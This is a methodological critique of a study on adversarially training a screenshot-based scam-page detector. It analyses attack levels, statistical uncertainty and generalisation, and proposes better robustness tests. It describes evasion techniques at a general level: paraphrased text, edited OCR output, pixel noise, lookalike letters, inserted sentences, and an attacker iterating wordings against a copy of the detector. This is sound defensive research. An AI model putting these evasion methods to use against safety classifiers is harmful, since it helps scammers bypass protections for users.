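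$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.816 \times 0.184}{500} + \frac{0.840 \times 0.160}{500}} \approx 0.024$$

The observed difference, 0.840 − 0.816 = 0.024, is about one standard error. If the two levels were equally hard, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 31% of the time. So the gap is no real evidence that level 3 was easier.

King and colleagues seem to have used the same 500 scam pages at every level, so the samples probably weren't independent. Whether the difference between levels 2 and 3 could be chance therefore depends on how many pages changed from missed to caught and how many changed the other way, which can't be worked out from the published totals. If all 80 pages missed at level 3 were among the 92 missed at level 2, then 12 pages changed from missed to caught and none changed the other way, which would rarely happen by chance. If no page was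 missed at both levels, 92 changed one way and 80 the other, and the difference could easily be chance.

Pages from the same campaign also resemble each other, so the detector may catch or miss them together. The main collection had 7,012 scam screenshots from only 74 campaigns, and two thirds of the screenshots showed fake software downloads. The 12 pages could therefore be near-copies of one or two designs. The other changes before retraining were much larger, with detection falling by 76 pages from level 1 to 2, 138 from level 3 to 4, and 262 from level 4 to 5.

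The cutoff adds further uncertainty. With only five false alarms in 500 harmless pages, the true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. A different sample of harmless pages would give a different cutoff, which could noticeably change the detection rates at levels where many scam pages score close to the cutoff.

The browser extension classifies a page by the higher of its two scores, not by this cutoff. King and colleagues don't report how many attacked pages would get past that rule, so the table doesn't show how often the extension would have failed.

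### What could the retrained detector have learned?

The paper doesn't specify whether King and colleagues altered the harmless pages as well as the scam pages. If they altered only scam pages, the retrained detector could have learned that garbled text or image noise means "scam". It would then do very well on a test in which only the scams were altered, without getting any better at recognising scams. It might also raise false alarms on harmless pages that Tesseract misreads.

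After retraining, the detector missed nine scams at level 4 but only three at level 5, which would fit this explanation. A detector that had learned to spot garbling would miss fewer scams at level 5, where the text is obviously garbled, than at level 4, where it can look normal. But this is weak evidence, because the gap is only six pages, or about 1.7 standard errors by the same calculation.

If the harmless pages were also altered, the results *before* retraining are harder to interpret. An attack on a harmless page would push its score towards "malicious". A few such pages would raise the cutoff, and the detector would then miss more scams even if the scams' scores hadn't changed.

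King and colleagues also don't say whether they recomputed the image attacks for the retrained detector. Noise computed for the old version may work less well on the new one. They call their attack white-box, which suggests they attacked whichever version they were testing, but they describe creating the attacked examples before retraining and don't mention creating new ones afterwards. They also don't give the number of PGD steps, and they aimed the attack at the image network rather than at the final verdict. A new attack computed for the retrained detector, with more steps and aimed at the verdict, might lower the 98–99.8% rates.

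They didn't train a comparison model on the same number of extra clean pages. This is a smaller problem, because the first version already caught every clean scam page in the test, so more clean data is unlikely to explain the rise from 4% to 99.4%.

The test was harder for the detector than a real attack in one way, because King and colleagues edited Tesseract's output directly. This let the image attack use the whole pixel-change budget while the text changed separately. A scammer who wanted to change both the OCR output and the image network's response would have to do so with the same pixel changes, under a single budget. The test was easier for the detector in another way, because gpt-4.1-mini wrote the altered texts without feedback from it. A scammer with a copy of the extension could try many wordings and keep the ones that worked.

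### Does adversarial training protect against unfamiliar text?

The same prompt and language model produced the altered texts for both training and testing. The results after retraining therefore measure how well the detector resists the kind of attack it had been trained on. Studies that withhold some attacks from training give a better idea of how well a detector would resist new ones.

Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, tested this on Laya, a model that assigns a text to one of several named options. They trained it on four families of text attack and kept nine other families for testing. They compared it with a control that had trained on the same number of extra examples, but without attacks. The figures give the share of correctly answered items on which an attack succeeded:

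| Attacks withheld from training | Control (%) | After adversarial training (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inserted sentences that push for one option | 33 | 3 |
| Unusual characters and irrelevant filler text | 25 | 20 |

The training carried over very well to new wordings of an inserted sentence, but much less to unusual characters and filler. Training on character noise alone even raised the success rate of the withheld filler attacks by 6 percentage points. After training on all four families, withheld attacks that aimed for a particular wrong option succeeded 5% of the time on average, but 58% of the time when Khan and P picked the best of 34 for each item. All their texts were synthetic, and they trained each version only once, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

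Spam filters for text messages show a similar pattern. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT filter that caught 99.0% of the unaltered spam messages in their robustness test. It still caught 96.9% when they inserted letters into common spam words, but only 41.3% when they used lookalike letters from other alphabets. When they trained it on some attacks and tested it on others, the protection carried over almost completely to similar changes but left a substantial gap for lookalike letters. The protection against similar changes may be somewhat overstated, because they took the messages for adversarial training from their test set, so the filter may have trained on altered versions of messages it later had to classify.

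Lookalike letters are probably a smaller problem for a detector that works from screenshots. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", so English OCR will usually return the Latin one. Invisible characters don't appear in the screenshot. For King and colleagues' detector, the more important unfamiliar changes are missing lines, long runs of misread characters, and single words an attacker has chosen.

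Misleading insertions may need their own training examples. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training against word swaps, or against small changes to the words' vectors, left models vulnerable to inserted text. Training on paraphrases did little to improve robustness. Combining methods gave broader protection, and could work better against a given attack than training on that attack alone. This is encouraging for King and colleagues' mixture of five levels. But Tamber and colleagues found that models can seem more robust than they are when an attacker tries too few changes. Their own attacks tested 256 candidates at each step, for up to 512 steps.

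Training a model on one kind of noise sometimes protects it against another. Tao and colleagues trained a BERT embedding model on character noise. With 10% of the characters replaced, the model then kept 59% of its quality, up from 52%, but the training helped only against character noise. Language models trained on dropped words, however, made predictions that were as stable under character noise as those of models trained on character noise. Tao and colleagues didn't test paraphrases or changes of meaning, which make up most of the five-level scale.

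Detectors can still miss familiar attacks. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-written text. The two winning teams caught 97.7% overall, but detection rates for the hardest attacks were only 49.2% for lookalike letters, 60.6% for paraphrases and 61.3% for synonyms, even though the teams had access to the code that generated the attacks. The adversarially trained detector in *Modeling the Attack* also caught only about half of the paraphrased texts.

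The 99.8% at level 2 is remarkably high compared with these results. This may be partly because paraphrasing removes the stylistic evidence that such detectors need but leaves the content of a scam in place. Retraining may also have taught the detector to rely on the screenshot and largely ignore the text, in which case it would do well at every text level without handling altered text any better.

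### A test that could separate the causes

Text and image strength need to vary independently. With six strengths of each, including clean, there are 36 combinations. King and colleagues tested only the diagonal, shown here with the detection rates before retraining:

| | Clean image | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean text | 100% | | | | | |
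| Level 1 | | 96.8% | | | | |
| Level 2 | | | 81.6% | | | |
| Level 3 | | | | 84.0% | | |
| Level 4 | | | | | 56.4% | |
| Level 5 | | | | | | 4.0% |

The first column would show what altered text does when the image is clean, and the top row would show what image noise does when the text is clean. The other cells would show whether the two attacks reinforce each other. If d(t, ε) is the detection rate at text level t and pixel budget ε, with 0 for clean, the extra damage from combining them is

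$$I(t,\varepsilon) = d(t,0) + d(0,\varepsilon) - d(0,0) - d(t,\varepsilon)$$

Suppose level 4 text alone lowered detection to 90%, and noise of 16/255 alone lowered it to 75%. If the losses added up, the combination would lower detection to 65%. The measured rate of 56.4% would mean that combining the attacks lowered detection by an extra 8.6 points.

The grid needs edited text because real OCR output depends on the image and can't vary independently. Testers should therefore add a seventh row, in which Tesseract reads each noisy screenshot and the detector receives the resulting text. They should fill this row twice, once with noise aimed only at the image network and once with noise aimed at both the network and Tesseract. The second version would show how much text damage an attacker can actually cause within a given pixel budget.

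Testers should recompute the image attacks for every version of the detector, aim them at the final verdict, and report the number of steps. They should also alter some of the harmless pages to check whether the detector treats any damage as a sign of a scam. They should still base the cutoff on unaltered harmless pages, because scammers have no reason to attack harmless pages.

The texts for the final test should come from a different source than the training texts, such as another language model, human writers or a program that searches for wordings the detector misses. Testers could also leave one level out of training and test on it. As a further safeguard, Khan and P finished one of their defences, a program that cleans up the text, before they saw any results on the withheld attacks, and recorded a digital fingerprint of its code to prove it.

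Larger samples would make small differences easier to interpret. With independent samples, testers would need about 3,900 scam pages per level for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between levels 2 and 3. They would probably need fewer if they used the same pages at every level and recorded each page's result. They should also keep whole campaigns out of training and calculate the uncertainty by campaign. Harmless pages are easier to find, since King and colleagues collected over 780,000 screenshots of them. With 5,000 harmless pages in the test, 50 pages instead of five would determine the cutoff, and the plausible range for the actual false positive rate would narrow to between 0.7% and 1.3%.

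Finally, people who haven't seen the original screenshots should look at the attacked ones and report whether they notice the noise, whether they can read the message, and what they are meant to do on the page. The altered text needs a separate check only if it represents new wording by the scammer. Readers would then have to confirm that the reworded page is still a scam.
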